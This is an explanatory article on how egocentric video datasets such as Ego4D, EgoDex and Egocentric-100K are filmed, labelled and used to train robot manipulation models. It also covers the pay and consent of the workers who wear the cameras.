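# First-Person Video Datasets Such as Ego4D as Training Data for Embodied AI

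## Why robots are trained on video from head-worn cameras

First-person video, also called egocentric video, is footage from a camera worn on the head or body that shows roughly what the wearer sees. Computer-vision researchers first collected it to study how machines might recognise everyday activities. Since 2022, robotics laboratories have also used it to train embodied agents, which are systems, usually robots, that perceive their surroundings and act in them through a body. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known collection, which holds 3,670 hours of daily life, including cooking, carpentry and cleaning. Newer collections are far larger, and much of their footage comes from people at work. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes factory workers in India who wear GoPro cameras on the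 job so that robots may eventually learn to do it.

Researchers use video of human hands to teach robots manipulation, which means using arms and hands to move, open, fold or assemble things. They do this even though the robots don't have human hands, because of how robots learn and the resources that learning requires.

### Learning by imitation

A robot policy is the program, now a neural network, that turns what the robot perceives into movement. Most of the policies discussed here learn by imitating demonstrations. A person makes the robot put a mug on a shelf many times while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands that moved the joints. In training, the network receives the images and joint positions from one moment of a recording, along with an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf". It outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of commands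 covering perhaps the next second. The training software compares the chunk with the recorded commands and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of the field, write the policy in a form that simplifies to

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, g)$$

This is the probability of an action *a* at time *t*, given everything observed so far (*o*) and the task (*g*); θ are the network's adjustable parameters. The simplest training error is the average squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. Many current models use a related method called flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into the demonstrated action in small steps.

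Researchers judge the result by validation loss and success rate. Validation loss is the prediction error on recordings held back from training. Success rate is the share of attempts in which a real robot finishes the task. The two can disagree, since a policy can predict nearly every command in a held-back mug recording and still close its gripper a centimetre short of the handle. Out-of-distribution tests are harder still because they use objects, scenes or tasks absent from the policy's final training data, such as a mug of another shape or a different kitchen.

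The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation. An operator steers the robot through a task, such as loading a dishwasher, using a virtual-reality controller or a smaller matching arm whose joints the robot copies. Teleoperation data records the robot's exact action at every instant, which is the information required for imitation.

### The shortage of robot recordings

Robot recordings are scarce. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of human and robot training data, gives a generous estimate of about 20,000 hours for all public robot recordings. It also lists a pooled collection of about 35,000 hours, but that figure includes data from simulated robots. Individual releases are much smaller. The largest real-robot release with a stated duration in the tables of *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data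 revised in November 2026, has 3,591 hours.

Robots are trained on video from head-worn cameras mainly because collecting data by teleoperating robots is expensive. Each hour of teleoperation requires a robot, a control rig and a trained operator, and someone has to set up the scene and reset it after every attempt. Even ALOHA, a two-armed platform known for being cheap, costs about $20,000 per station.

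First-person collections are much larger. *Egocentric-100K*, a public set of factory footage, contains 100,405 hours. HumanNet, compiled largely from the web, contains a million hours, more than 800,000 of them first-person. In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released 100,000 hours from an internal corpus of a million (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The Chinese retailer JD.com wants ten million hours within two years and may enlist up to 600,000 people to film them, according to the technology reporter 易 (2026) in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*.

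DROID, a well-known robot dataset, contains 350 hours collected by 50 people over a year, or seven hours per person. *Egocentric-100K* has almost the same average, 7.06 hours, but its 14,228 contributors recorded about 100,000 hours in total. It could have so many more contributors because factory workers can record with a head-worn camera while doing their usual jobs, whereas a teleoperator needs a robot and can't do other work while collecting data.

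The hours are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues caution that collections count hours differently, that some add up several cameras filming the same event, and that some include other collections. Hour counts can also understate the human footage. When Ma and colleagues prepared 100 hours of each kind, the human footage yielded about 45,000 separate movement sequences and the robot recordings about 8,000, because robot arms move slowly and spend long stretches idle. Ordinary human video also contains no robot commands, so the totals measure how much manipulation has been filmed rather than how much a robot can learn from it.

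Laboratories therefore mix their sources. NVIDIA's robot model GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 23,500 hours of teleoperation and 10,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). Human video therefore made up about 92 per cent of these hours. Handheld grippers are a compromise between human video and teleoperation. A person does the task with a device shaped like the robot's own gripper, so the recording captures a motion that the robot can more or less reproduce, but somebody has to carry the device around. Simulation is a cheap alternative because it can produce robot actions in any quantity, but its physics is only approximate.

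### Why the camera sits on the head

The web already holds vast amounts of video of people doing things, but most of it is filmed by someone else standing a few metres away, so the hands take up a small part of the picture. A head-worn camera is within arm's length of the work. Grauman and colleagues found that the mounting matters a good deal, because a GoPro tilted downwards gives a sharp view of hands and objects, while smart glasses that point straight ahead miss whatever happens close to the body.

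Video from a head-worn camera also resembles the video from a robot's own camera. Many two-armed robots and humanoids have a camera mounted above their arms and pointed down at their grippers. The two views match only roughly, because a person's head bobs and turns while a robot's camera may be fixed in place at a different height. But the head-worn view is still closer to the robot's than the view from a tripod across the room.

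Editing can remove the part of an action that a robot needs to see. A recipe video, for example, may cut from a sealed jar to an open one. A typical raw clip in *Ego4D* lasts eight minutes, compared with the ten-second clips common in earlier video research, and it keeps the reaching, the waiting and the changes of grip. The drawbacks are blur from head movement, footage in which nothing useful happens, and hands that hide the point where they touch the object.

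The web can still be a source of training video. HumanNet shows that people have uploaded a great deal of first-person footage of their own accord. Roboticists prefer the first-person viewpoint, wherever the video comes from.

### From a human body to a robot body

The embodiment gap is the set of differences in appearance, shape, motion and sensing between a human body and a robot. A person lifts a mug by curling fingers through its handle, but a robot with two flat jaws has to pinch the rim, so it can't lift the mug by copying the person's motion. Engineers express part of the gap in degrees of freedom (DoF), the number of independent ways a hand or arm can move. A human hand has more than twenty, while a simple gripper has only one, which opens and closes its jaws.

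Developers try to cross the gap by training in stages:

- **Pretraining** is the long, broad first stage. The model might take in footage from thousands of kitchens, with no particular robot in view.
- **Mid-training** is an optional bridge that uses matched human and robot data. A person and a robot might fold the same towels at the same table, filmed from the same angle.
- **Post-training** fine-tunes the model on the target robot and its tasks, for instance on teleoperated demonstrations of one robot loading one dishwasher.

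Training can use far more human data than robot data. In *EgoScale* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA, Berkeley and Maryland pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of human video. Their mid-training set had just 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, according to Labellerr's *How NVIDIA EgoScale Trains Robots Using Human Hand Movements*.

The case for pretraining on human video and then post-training on robot data rests on a distinction Ma and colleagues make between what the two stages need. Pretraining needs many objects, rooms and ways of handling things, and human video provides more of this variety per dollar. Post-training needs data that matches one particular robot, which only robot data does. This approach works only if a modest amount of robot data can correct what the model learned wrongly about the body from human footage. That has to be tested, and it may well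 be possible for wiping a table but not for threading a needle.

### Models that act and models that predict

Two families of model dominate this work. One is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. For example, given a picture of a wet table and the instruction "wipe up the spill", it outputs arm movements. Developers build a VLA from a pretrained vision-language model, which can already describe photographs, so the VLA starts with some knowledge of objects such as sponges.

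The other family grew out of world models. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. From a picture of a full glass and a movement that tips it, the model should generate water spreading across the table. On its own this moves nothing. A world-action model (WAM), usually built on a video generator, learns to predict both the future video and the actions. *EVO-WAM* (2026) gives a compact definition:

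$$(\hat V_k, \hat A_k) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k, \ell)$$

For each chunk, the model samples predicted video and actions jointly, based on the recent images and robot state and the instruction. If the instruction is to close a drawer, it would generate frames of the drawer sliding shut and the arm commands meant to shut it.

The distinction matters for human video because a policy trained purely by imitation needs an action for each example, which the footage lacks, while a video predictor needs only the next frames. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one design with two separate networks. The first predicts future frames and can train on any video. The second infers which robot commands would produce that future, and it trains on the smaller stock of robot recordings. VLAs can also use human video if researchers first estimate the missing actions, as in *EgoScale*.

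### Ten seconds of a bottle cap

Suppose a person wearing a head camera opens a bottle of water. The left hand steadies the bottle while the right hand grips the cap, turns it anticlockwise, lets go and repeats the motion, then lifts the cap away. In the ten seconds this takes, the camera records 300 images at thirty frames a second. No sensor measures how hard the fingers squeeze or how much twist it takes to break the seal. A robot can still get visual features, estimated actions and predictions of how the scene changes from the clip.

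An encoder is a network that condenses an image into a list of numbers, called features, which a policy uses in place of raw pixels. To train one on a first-person clip of someone opening a bottle, researchers may blank out patches of a frame and have the network fill them in, or have it match the frames to a caption such as "unscrews the bottle cap". The resulting features may distinguish a capped bottle from an open one, and a hand near the cap from a hand on it, while leaving out irrelevant details such as the tablecloth. They may not distinguish a tight cap from one that is half a turn loose, because the two look almost identical and filling in blank patches does little to train the network to tell them apart. The features also contain no movement, so the robot still has to learn the twist from demonstrations of its own, though researchers hope it will need fewer of them.

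Hand-tracking software can estimate the right wrist's position and orientation in each video frame, and how far each finger bends. The change from one frame to the next is then used in place of the missing robot command, and is called a pseudo-action label. For a video of someone unscrewing a bottle cap, the labels would describe these steps: move to the cap, close the fingertips, rotate, open, rotate back, repeat, lift. Retargeting converts the hand poces into joint positions that a given robot hand can reach. A five-fingered robot hand might copy the fingers fairly directly, but a one-DoF gripper, which can only open and close, has to do all the turning with the arm's wrist joint. The estimates tend to be least accurate during the grip, when the hand hides its own fingertips from the camera. Even good estimates don't include force, so a robot may follow the path exactly while its gripper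 slips around the cap.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between fully converting human clips into robot-style demonstrations and extracting only limited information from them, such as where the fingers touched the cap or how close the task is to completion.

A model can learn from first-person video to predict how a scene changes. Given the opening seconds of a clip of someone opening a bottle, it learns to generate the rest, in which the cap turns with the fingers, rises and comes away while the bottle stays in place. This training requires no hand tracking. To make the model respond to actions as well when the clip has no recorded ones, researchers can have it infer latent actions, which are learned codes for what changed between frames. One code may come to represent the cap turning, though nobody assigned it that meaning. Another may represent the wearer tilting their head, which is of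 no use to a robot. Researchers then need some robot recordings to link the codes to motor commands. The link can be ambiguous because a gripper and a five-fingered hand would open the same bottle with different motions.

A developer can use the same ten seconds of video more than once. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained a model on each clip's future frames and pseudo-action labels together.

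## What the main collections contain and how they are filmed

How much a robot can learn from first-person video depends on decisions made before filming: who wears the camera, where it points, which other sensors run, and whether the wearer gets any instructions. Those decisions have changed with the purpose of the collections. Early teams wanted software that could recognise activities, and later teams wanted exact hand positions. Companies that now collect for robots want very large amounts of video of ordinary work.

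### Ego4D

Facebook and 13 universities spent two years making *Ego4D*. Its 3,670 hours of video come from 931 people in 74 locations across nine countries, who wore a camera for one to ten hours at a time and mostly went about an ordinary day. Grauman and colleagues used a US government survey of how people spend their time to identify everyday activities, then looked for people whose routines would together cover most of them, from cleaning and crafts to shopping and office meetings. The teams recruited by word of mouth, advertisements and community notice boards, and some sought out bakers, carpenters, landscapers and mechanics. Among the 64 per cent of participants with demographic details, 45 per cent are women and 96 people are over 50.

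The teams filmed different kinds of activity. The Hyderabad team shipped GoPros to coordinators in five Indian states and collected 660 hours of video from 138 people, some of whom were making bricks by hand, knitting or making egg cartons. Carnegie Mellon University recorded more than 500 hours in Pittsburgh, much of it showing carpenters, mechanics, tree surgeons and other skilled workers. The team at its Rwanda campus deliberately filmed tasks as people there usually do them, such as washing laundry by hand. The Tokyo team recruited 81 people through a temporary employment agency and filmed them cooking at home or doing origami and woodwork in the laboratory.

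Other teams filmed much less handiwork. The University of Minnesota's 313 hours show groups playing cards, talking while cooking or putting up a tent. Participants in Saudi Arabia snorkelled and played golf. Facebook filmed its 400 hours on six sets in its research laboratories, including mock apartments and a grocery store, where 206 paid participants shopped, watched television and dealt with fake bills. The full collection therefore includes a lot of sitting and talking, as well as manual work such as brickmaking, for anyone using it to train a robot.

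The teams used seven models of head-mounted camera so that software trained on the footage wouldn't depend on the quirks of one device. The cameras had different sensors, so each extra signal covers only part of the collection. Audio is available for 2,535 hours, and 836 hours have readings from an inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses acceleration and rotation. About 491 hours come with a 3D scan of the surroundings. Stereo video, which uses two lenses to help judge depth, makes up 80 hours. Eye tracking covers only 45 hours, or just over 1 per cent of the total. No device recorded finger positions.

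All of the video has written narration. Annotators watched a clip of up to five minutes and summarised it. They then watched it again, pausing to write a sentence each time something happened, as if describing the video to a friend on the phone. Two people narrated each clip independently. The narrations average 13.2 sentences a minute, but the rate depends on the activity. A video of someone watching television has 0.17 sentences a minute, and one of someone harvesting crops has 63.6. Most sentences are very short, such as "C picks up the detergent", where C is the camera wearer.

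The narrations contain 1,772 different verbs and 4,336 nouns. Grauman and colleagues grouped these into 115 verb categories and 478 noun categories for labelling, so that "cut", "chop" and "slice" count as the same action. This is sensible for recognising what someone is doing, but a robot has to move the knife differently to chop and to slice.

*Ego4D* also came with five benchmarks, which are tasks with labelled examples and a scoring rule for comparing researchers' software. In Episodic Memory, the software searches the wearer's past video for the answer to a question such as "What did I put in the drawer?" Hands and Objects covers moments when the wearer changes the state of something, for instance by pulling a plant out of the ground. Audio-Visual Diarization means working out who spoke when. In Social Interactions, the software determines whether the people in view are looking at or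 talking to the wearer. Forecasting covers where the wearer will walk, which object they will touch next and where their hands will go. Of all these tasks, predicting hand positions is the closest to controlling a robot.

Grauman and colleagues list several biases in Ego4D. Its 74 filming locations don't cover most of the world, and the camera wearers mostly live in cities or college towns. Much of the filming took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so there is plenty of cooking, cleaning and craft but little footage of large public events. Camera batteries don't last all day, so people tended to film the more active parts of their day. The narrators worked at two sites in Africa, and their written descriptions reflect local word choice. The pandemic and battery biases probably help robotics, since they led to more footage of household chores and less of people sitting still.

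### From naming actions to tracking hands

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher et al., 2026) compares its own collection with twelve others, using the figures each collection's makers report. Before *Ego4D*, the largest first-person collections came from kitchens. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 has 100 hours of video from 37 people, who filmed themselves in their own kitchens without a script. It classifies actions by verb and noun, and *Ego4D* follows its method of pausing the video to narrate it.

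In Ego-Exo4D, a later collection of skilled activities, the performer wears Aria glasses, a research device made by Meta, while four or five fixed cameras film the same performance from outside. The collection has 740 participants in 13 cities and 1,286 hours of video across all cameras, of which 221 hours are first-person.

A label such as "opens jar" may be enough to test whether software recognises an action, but it doesn't help a program that has to move five fingers, so other teams built collections that record the position of the hand from moment to moment. For HOI4D, nine people handled objects in 610 indoor rooms while wearing a helmet with a camera that measures depth as well as colour. The resulting 2.4 million frames, a few dozen hours at ordinary frame rates, come with 3D poses for both the hand and the object. In Assembly101, 53 people put toys together at a laboratory desk,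 filmed by eight fixed cameras and four on a headset. According to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, Meta recorded HOT3D with Aria glasses and its Quest 3 headset. The dataset includes the 3D shape of the hands and the position and orientation of each object.

EgoDex has 829 hours of video, far more than HOI4D or Assembly101. Participants recorded it wearing the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that tracks the wearer's hands, fingers and upper body while filming. Limiting the recordings to 194 tabletop tasks made precise tracking possible at this scale, but it means EgoDex has nothing like the bricklaying yards and mechanics' workshops in Ego4D.

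### Collections made for robots

Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) argue in *EgoVerse* that Ego4D, EPIC-KITCHENS and similar collections are poorly suited to robots because the people in them often do things that no current robot could do, the footage lacks exact hand poses, and the activity is too loosely organised to turn into a demonstration. EgoVerse, which universities and companies built together, is meant to have "bounded diversity". It includes only tasks that a typical two-armed mobile robot could manage, but varies the rooms, objects and people.

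University laboratories record a part called EgoVerse-A, all filming the same six tasks, including placing a cup on a saucer, folding a T-shirt and scooping beans into a container. The demonstrator wears Aria glasses, whose side cameras can often still capture a hand after it has left the main picture. Working in an area of about 40 by 60 centimetres, the demonstrator repeats the task five to ten times in roughly five minutes, with the objects in new positions. Each laboratory buys its own objects, so the cups differ from site to site.

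Companies supply EgoVerse-I, which covers nearly 2,000 tasks. Their wearers use custom headgear, usually with two fisheye cameras, and are told to keep their hands in view. Reviewers remove stretches with little manipulation, and the remaining footage has a written description for every one or two seconds. Both parts of EgoVerse include the positions of 21 points on each hand and the position and orientation of the head.

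EgoVerse has 1,362 hours of video from 2,087 people. Punamiya and colleagues give almost the same totals for EgoVerse-I alone, so the controlled laboratory recordings must be a small share. They intend the collection to keep growing and offer a cheap way to contribute, which is to record with an iPhone on a head strap. Amirian and colleagues note that the project's website listed 4,003 hours by November 2026.

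For *Egocentric-100K*, the start-up Build AI put a single fisheye camera on each factory worker. The footage is split into about two million silent clips with a median length of three minutes. Each clip's data file lists the factory, worker, duration and video format, and each worker's folder includes a description of the lens. There is no narration, task name or hand tracking. The picture is only 456 by 256 pixels, so a hand that fills a fifth of its width is about 90 pixels across. The low resolution keeps the collection down to about 25 terabytes, but a thread or a small screw may well be invisible.

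The San Francisco company Hub Labs released HubEgo-100K in November 2026 in an attempt to cover many workplaces without losing detail. Contributors strap a phone to their heads and film a named task during their own work, such as bricklaying, plumbing, cutting hair or soldering. Manufacturing makes up only 5.4 per cent of the hours. The video has about eighteen times as many pixels per frame as Build AI's, and the phone's motion sensors take about 100 readings a second. A vision-language model keeps only the stretches in which the contributor's hands are doing the named task, and two such models check sampled frames for hands. Models also write the descriptions, which contain 1,429 distinct verbs and 3,709 distinct nouns. This vocabulary is nearly as large as that of *Ego4D*, whose descriptions came from people who watched every clip.

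NVIDIA's Human-1M is a large dataset that, according to O'Shei, pairs first-person video with continuous head and hand tracking and with descriptions in words. HumanNet draws mainly on web video, so its makers did not control where the camera pointed.

Most of the table comes from the comparison by Amirian and colleagues. A dash means that they, or O'Shei for Human-1M, give no value.

| Collection | Hours | People | Setting | Scripted? | Hand tracking | Access |
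|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ego4D* | 3,670 | 931 | Daily life, 74 locations | Mostly not | No | Licence agreement |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 | 45 home kitchens | No | No | Non-commercial |
| Ego-Exo4D | 1,286 (221 first-person) | 740 | Skilled activities, 123 scenes | Chosen activities | Poses included | Licence agreement |
| HOI4D | — (2.4 million frames) | 9 | 610 indoor rooms | Yes | Hand and object poses | — |
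| EgoDex | 829 | — | Tabletop, 194 tasks | Yes | Hands, fingers, upper body | Non-commercial, no altered versions |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 2,087 | Laboratories and real sites, 240 scenes | Set tasks | 21 points per hand | — |
| *Egocentric-100K* | 100,405 | 14,228 | Factories | No | No | Apache 2.0, after giving contact details |
| HubEgo-100K | 10,124 | 12,227 | 83% of hours in workplaces | Named task, no script | No | CC BY 4.0 |
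| Human-1M | 100,000 | — | — | — | Head and hands | Public download |

Some datasets' names suggest more data than is publicly available. HubEgo-100K has about 10,000 hours so far, and the 100,000 in its name is a target. Human-1M is named after NVIDIA's full internal collection, of which only a tenth is public. Some firms release a free portion to advertise the full collection. Human Archive's *500hr-samples*, for example, shows 5,562 people in hotels, restaurants, warehouses and homes, and the full collection is offered for sale on its page.

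A company can build a product on Egocentric-100K or HubEgo-100K, because their licences, Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0, allow commercial use. EgoDex has the precise finger tracking that a robot company would want, but its licence prohibits commercial use.

More hours do not necessarily mean more variety. The median contributor to HubEgo-100K filmed for 21 minutes, whereas *Ego4D* has nearly four hours per wearer and *Egocentric-100K* about seven. Seven hours at one sewing machine may contain the same seam several hundred times. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating one video 100,000 times might add up to 100,000 hours but would add hardly any useful information. HubEgo-100K can be lopsided too, and small collections often are. In Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a set of 120 hours from a single region, mopping floors takes up 47 per cent of the time.

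### Who wears the cameras now

At a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, Hadid and Khandekar met Shoba Kirubakaran, who was packing aprons with a GoPro on her head for the third time. Nobody at the company had told her that the footage was for training robots, and she found out from the reporters. Kirubakaran has worked there for ten years, six days a week from about nine to six, and earns $90 a month, or less than 40 US cents an hour.

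Some Indian workers volunteer to wear the camera because they are paid by the hour for the footage. Many others, like Kirubakaran, seem to have no choice. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, calls this exploitation of labour.

A local company called Objectways collects such footage and sells it to AI developers. It has also furnished one floor as a three-bedroom home, where employees film themselves chopping onions. Most clients for household footage are American, so Objectways also pays people in the United States to film their housework. An employee gave plates as an example of why this matters. Many Indian households use stainless steel plates, which survive a hard grip or a fall, but a robot that handled an American ceramic plate the same way would break it. Footage from American kitchens shows the kind of plates the robot would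 handle, although it doesn't record how hard people grip them.

易 describes a seamstress in China, under the pseudonym Zhang Li, whose factory handed out head-mounted cameras and offered workers an extra 10 yuan for each hour they wore one. Nearly everyone there now wears one. The workers know about the bonus, but many don't know where the video goes and don't much care.

Other people film at home through an app. Mifeng Technology (觅蜂科技), which grew out of a Chinese robot maker, rents out cameras and advertises pay of up to 45 yuan an hour. When 易 tried the platform in October 2026, the basic rate was 20 yuan per hour of accepted video, and the full bonus required a high daily total. 易 filmed half an hour of chores such as wiping tables, had a little over 20 minutes accepted, and earned less than 10 yuan. The camera normally rented for about 39 yuan a day, or 19 yuan on a promotion that required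 renting for at least a week. At the basic rate, someone paying the normal rent would need almost two hours of accepted video a day to break even.

This kind of human video sells for roughly 100 to 300 yuan an hour, compared with 500 to 1,000 for teleoperation data. The difference in price is much smaller than the difference in the number of hours available. From that price, companies have to buy cameras, find workplaces, clean and label the video, and cover the loss when a client rejects a batch. An order may also pass through several layers of subcontractors before it reaches the person wearing the camera.

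The American robot company Figure launched an app called Index in August 2026 that pays people to film themselves cooking and tidying. By October, according to its founder, users in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million videos. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a start-up that makes a 45-gram camera worn on the head, chest or wrist. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing, and it wants ten million by March 2027. Clients also ask for wrist footage, to capture contacts that a head camera might miss.

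JD.com announced its own ten-million-hour plan in April 2026. It has designed a camera called JoyEgoCam and wants to film in warehouses, shops, neighbourhoods and homes. If all 600,000 people took part, each would have to supply about 17 hours, or two to three working days. That makes the target plausible, although finding enough different tasks for them to film may be harder.

### What the wearers agree to

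*Ego4D*'s participants generally knew what they were agreeing to before they put on a camera. At the University of Bristol, for example, a researcher explained the procedure and answered questions in a video call, and the team mailed a camera only after the participant signed a consent form. Project-wide rules let wearers withdraw at any time and review and cut their own footage. Indiana University sent participants a copy of their video within a few days so they could point out anything they wanted blurred or removed. Ethics committees reviewed the plans where institutions required it.

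Kirubakaran had none of this. A factory worker may also find it hard to refuse when the employer hands out the cameras, even if someone explains what they are for. Zhang Li's bonus makes the exchange look more like a choice, but a worker who doesn't know where the video will go can hardly weigh 10 yuan against the chance that the footage will help replace her.

Publishers of these collections differ in how much they disclose about the people who wore the cameras. Humaid states that its wearers are trained operators who agreed to both the filming and the public release. The page for *Egocentric-100K* describes the lens calibration at length but doesn't mention consent, pay or the country of filming. The workers may have consented, but someone who downloads the videos has no way to tell.

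The wearer's consent does not cover other people in the picture. *Ego4D* left some indoor recordings unblurred because everyone present had agreed to show their faces. University teams checked the rest by hand for faces, number plates, addresses, phone screens and tattoos. At Bristol, 36 per cent of videos needed some redaction. As an exception, the University of Minnesota's ethics board allowed filming of passers-by in public places without their consent.

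At Carnegie Mellon, software looked for faces and number plates in 500 hours of video, then people removed its false alarms, marked what it had missed and checked everything again. The human work took 780 hours. At the same rate, checking *Egocentric-100K* would take more than 150,000 hours, or about 80 people working full-time for a year, and JD.com's ten million hours of video would take 100 times as much work. Factory footage may be easier to check than footage of a city street, which could take ten hours per hour of video, but co-workers stand close together and their faces will often be in view.

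New collections therefore leave most of the checking to software. For HubEgo-100K, models check one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text. The system cuts every frame it flags as showing a child, and every run of flagged faces or text, with a margin of five seconds on each side. If it flags a face or text in just one frame, it withholds the whole segment. Amirian and colleagues let human reviewers overrule these decisions, but the reviewers don't see all the footage. Cutting a scene protects a bystander better than blurring their face, because clothing or a voice could still identify them after blurring. But a face that appears for only a second or two can fall between the sampled frames.

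*Ego4D*'s promise that people could withdraw would also be hard to keep for a collection that anyone may copy, such as *Egocentric-100K*. Its page showed 245,334 downloads in one month. Build AI asks for contact details before it gives access, but the Apache licence lets users pass the videos on. Even if the company deleted a worker's folder on request, it couldn't recall the copies.

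## How much physical interaction the footage records

A dataset's total hours include time wearers spend walking, chatting and waiting, so they overstate how much object handling it contains. Video also leaves out much of what the hands do, including how hard they grip. *Ego4D* is a good place to start measuring both problems because its makers labelled part of it in fine detail.

### Labels for contact and change

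*Ego4D*'s Hands and Objects labels describe object state changes. A change can be temporary, such as switching on a machine, or permanent, such as chopping a tomato or mixing cement powder with water.

Annotators began with a narrated action, such as cutting the stem off a carrot, and an eight-second snippet of video centred on it. They chose a verb and then marked three frames. The point-of-no-return frame shows the start of a change the camera wearer can't easily reverse, which for the carrot is roughly when the knife goes in. The other two show the carrot whole beforehand and without its stem afterwards. Annotators also drew boxes around the hands, the carrot and the knife, named the objects, and recorded the type of change, such as "remove" or "burn".

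The first release had about 825,000 bounding boxes, of which about 505,000 surround hands, 280,000 surround objects and only 40,000 surround tools. The most common verbs are "put" and "take", and many others appear less often. A robot trained on this sample would have many examples of picking up and setting down, but far fewer of any particular skill such as unscrewing.

These labels covered 120 hours of video from 406 people. The appendices also list 196 hours in 88,585 eight-second clips, but that total counts some footage more than once because the clips overlap when one action closely follows another. Ego4D's *Updates* reports that the team doubled the labelled footage to 243 hours in February 2023, which is still less than 7 per cent of the collection.

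The other 93 per cent may also contain interaction. Ego4D's *FHO Overview*, a guide to the labels, says the team labelled only a sample because time and money were limited. Grauman and colleagues scored each kind of activity from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to involve handling objects, with watching television at 0 and carpentry at 3, and used the scores to choose what to label. Annotators could also reject a snippet if nothing was being handled or the changing object was out of view. The labelled hours therefore contain more handling of objects than Ego4D as a whole, and can't be scaled up to give a total.

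A related set of labels covers time to contact. Annotators marked the first frame in which the wearer touches an object, with a hand or a tool, and drew boxes around the object in that frame and in several earlier ones. A model receives the video up to a point before the touch and must predict which object the wearer will touch, what they will do with it and how many seconds remain, to within a quarter of a second.

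There are 64,798 examples of this kind. Only about 30 per cent of the labelled actions had a contact frame, perhaps because the hand is already holding the object when many of the snippets start. For this task, Grauman and colleagues merged "take", "carry", "lift", "pull" and "remove" into one verb because nobody can tell them apart before they happen. A robot would have to distinguish them, since pulling a drawer and lifting a pan require forces in different directions.

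These moments were hard for software to locate, even with labels to learn from. In a 2022 competition that Grauman and colleagues describe, the best entry correctly judged whether a clip contained a state change 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. It placed the point of no return with an average error of 0.516 seconds. Always choosing the middle frame gives an error of about one second, and the winners made use of the moment's tendency to fall near the middle. Newer models may well do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the footage. Scissors cutting into paper barely change how the paper looks, and a match being lit may take up only a few pixels.

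### How much survives selection

Robotics teams can use *Ego4D*'s video without its labels, but they need clips in which software can track the hands. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on 273 hours of *Ego4D* video, about 7 per cent of the dataset. They selected their full pool of about 1,850 hours of human video from some 18,000 hours of raw footage.

The share of footage kept varied widely between collections. Yuan and colleagues kept 634 of EgoDex's 829 hours, or 76 per cent, which makes sense for tabletop tasks that people recorded with a hand-tracking headset. They kept 56 hours from EPIC-KITCHENS, more than half of the 100 hours in its larger version. Much of the discarded footage was probably their own. The public collections they used total roughly 5,000 hours, which would leave about 13,000 that they filmed themselves, and only 867 of those are in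 the pool. If that estimate is right, filming for robots doesn't by itself prevent most of the footage from being discarded.

The *Ego4D* clips came from VITRA, a set of about a million clips with estimated hand movements attached. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation*, describe how software made them without any human labelling:

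1. It estimates how the camera moved and where both hands were in three dimensions, then smooths the hand paths and removes outliers.
2. It cuts the video wherever a wrist reaches its lowest speed within a half-second window, because hands tend to slow down between one action and the next.
3. It takes eight frames from each piece, draws the path of the palm on them and sends them to GPT-4.1, a vision-language model. The model writes an instruction that fits the movement, or "N/A" if it finds no meaningful action.

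The resulting clips last about a second on average. Microsoft lists 948,683 of them from *Ego4D* in the public release, and 48 per cent show cooking or cleaning. The software cuts the left and right hands' movements separately, so the same second of video can appear in two clips, and the 273 hours may include some footage twice. VITRA's *Instructions for Preparing Human Hand V-L-A Data* puts the accuracy of the labels after filtering at roughly 90 per cent, based on manual inspection.

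Yuan and colleagues applied further filters, removing clips with unusable video, hand tracks or camera paths. The 7 per cent is what remained after these particular steps, and the rest of the footage is not all useless. A clip may clearly show someone kneading dough and still be removed because the software lost track of a thumb. HOI4D consists entirely of people handling objects and has a few dozen hours of video, but Yuan and colleagues' pool contains only 1.5 hours of it, a difference that a lack of hand activity can't explain.

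A world model can learn from video without hand tracks, so it could also use some of the rejected footage. The usable share of *Ego4D* is therefore probably well above 7 per cent for some kinds of training, though the exact share depends on the method.

Still, many hours of *Ego4D* record little physical interaction. About 764 hours, or a fifth of the dataset, contain conversation that the team considered suitable for its speech and social tasks. People sometimes talk while they cook or deal cards, but a robot could learn little about using its hands from much of this footage. Walking is another large category. When Grauman and colleagues looked for videos of people moving around, they found that these hardly overlapped with the videos of people handling objects. Other footage records people sitting still, for instance in front of the television.

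Software can't find the useful parts of the footage just by measuring how much the picture changes. Grauman and colleagues measured how much the view changed during each video. Playing the piano, making bricks and reading all scored low, because the scene stays the same while the hands move. A filter that kept only the video with the most change would discard the piano playing and brickmaking and keep footage of the wearer walking down a street.

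Some hand activity is missing because the camera pointed straight ahead. Facebook, for example, recorded all its footage with Vuzix Blade smart glasses, which face this way. If a wearer buttoned a coat or opened a jar held against the stomach, the glasses would record the opposite wall. Blur and hands that hide each other also spoil some footage from well-aimed cameras.

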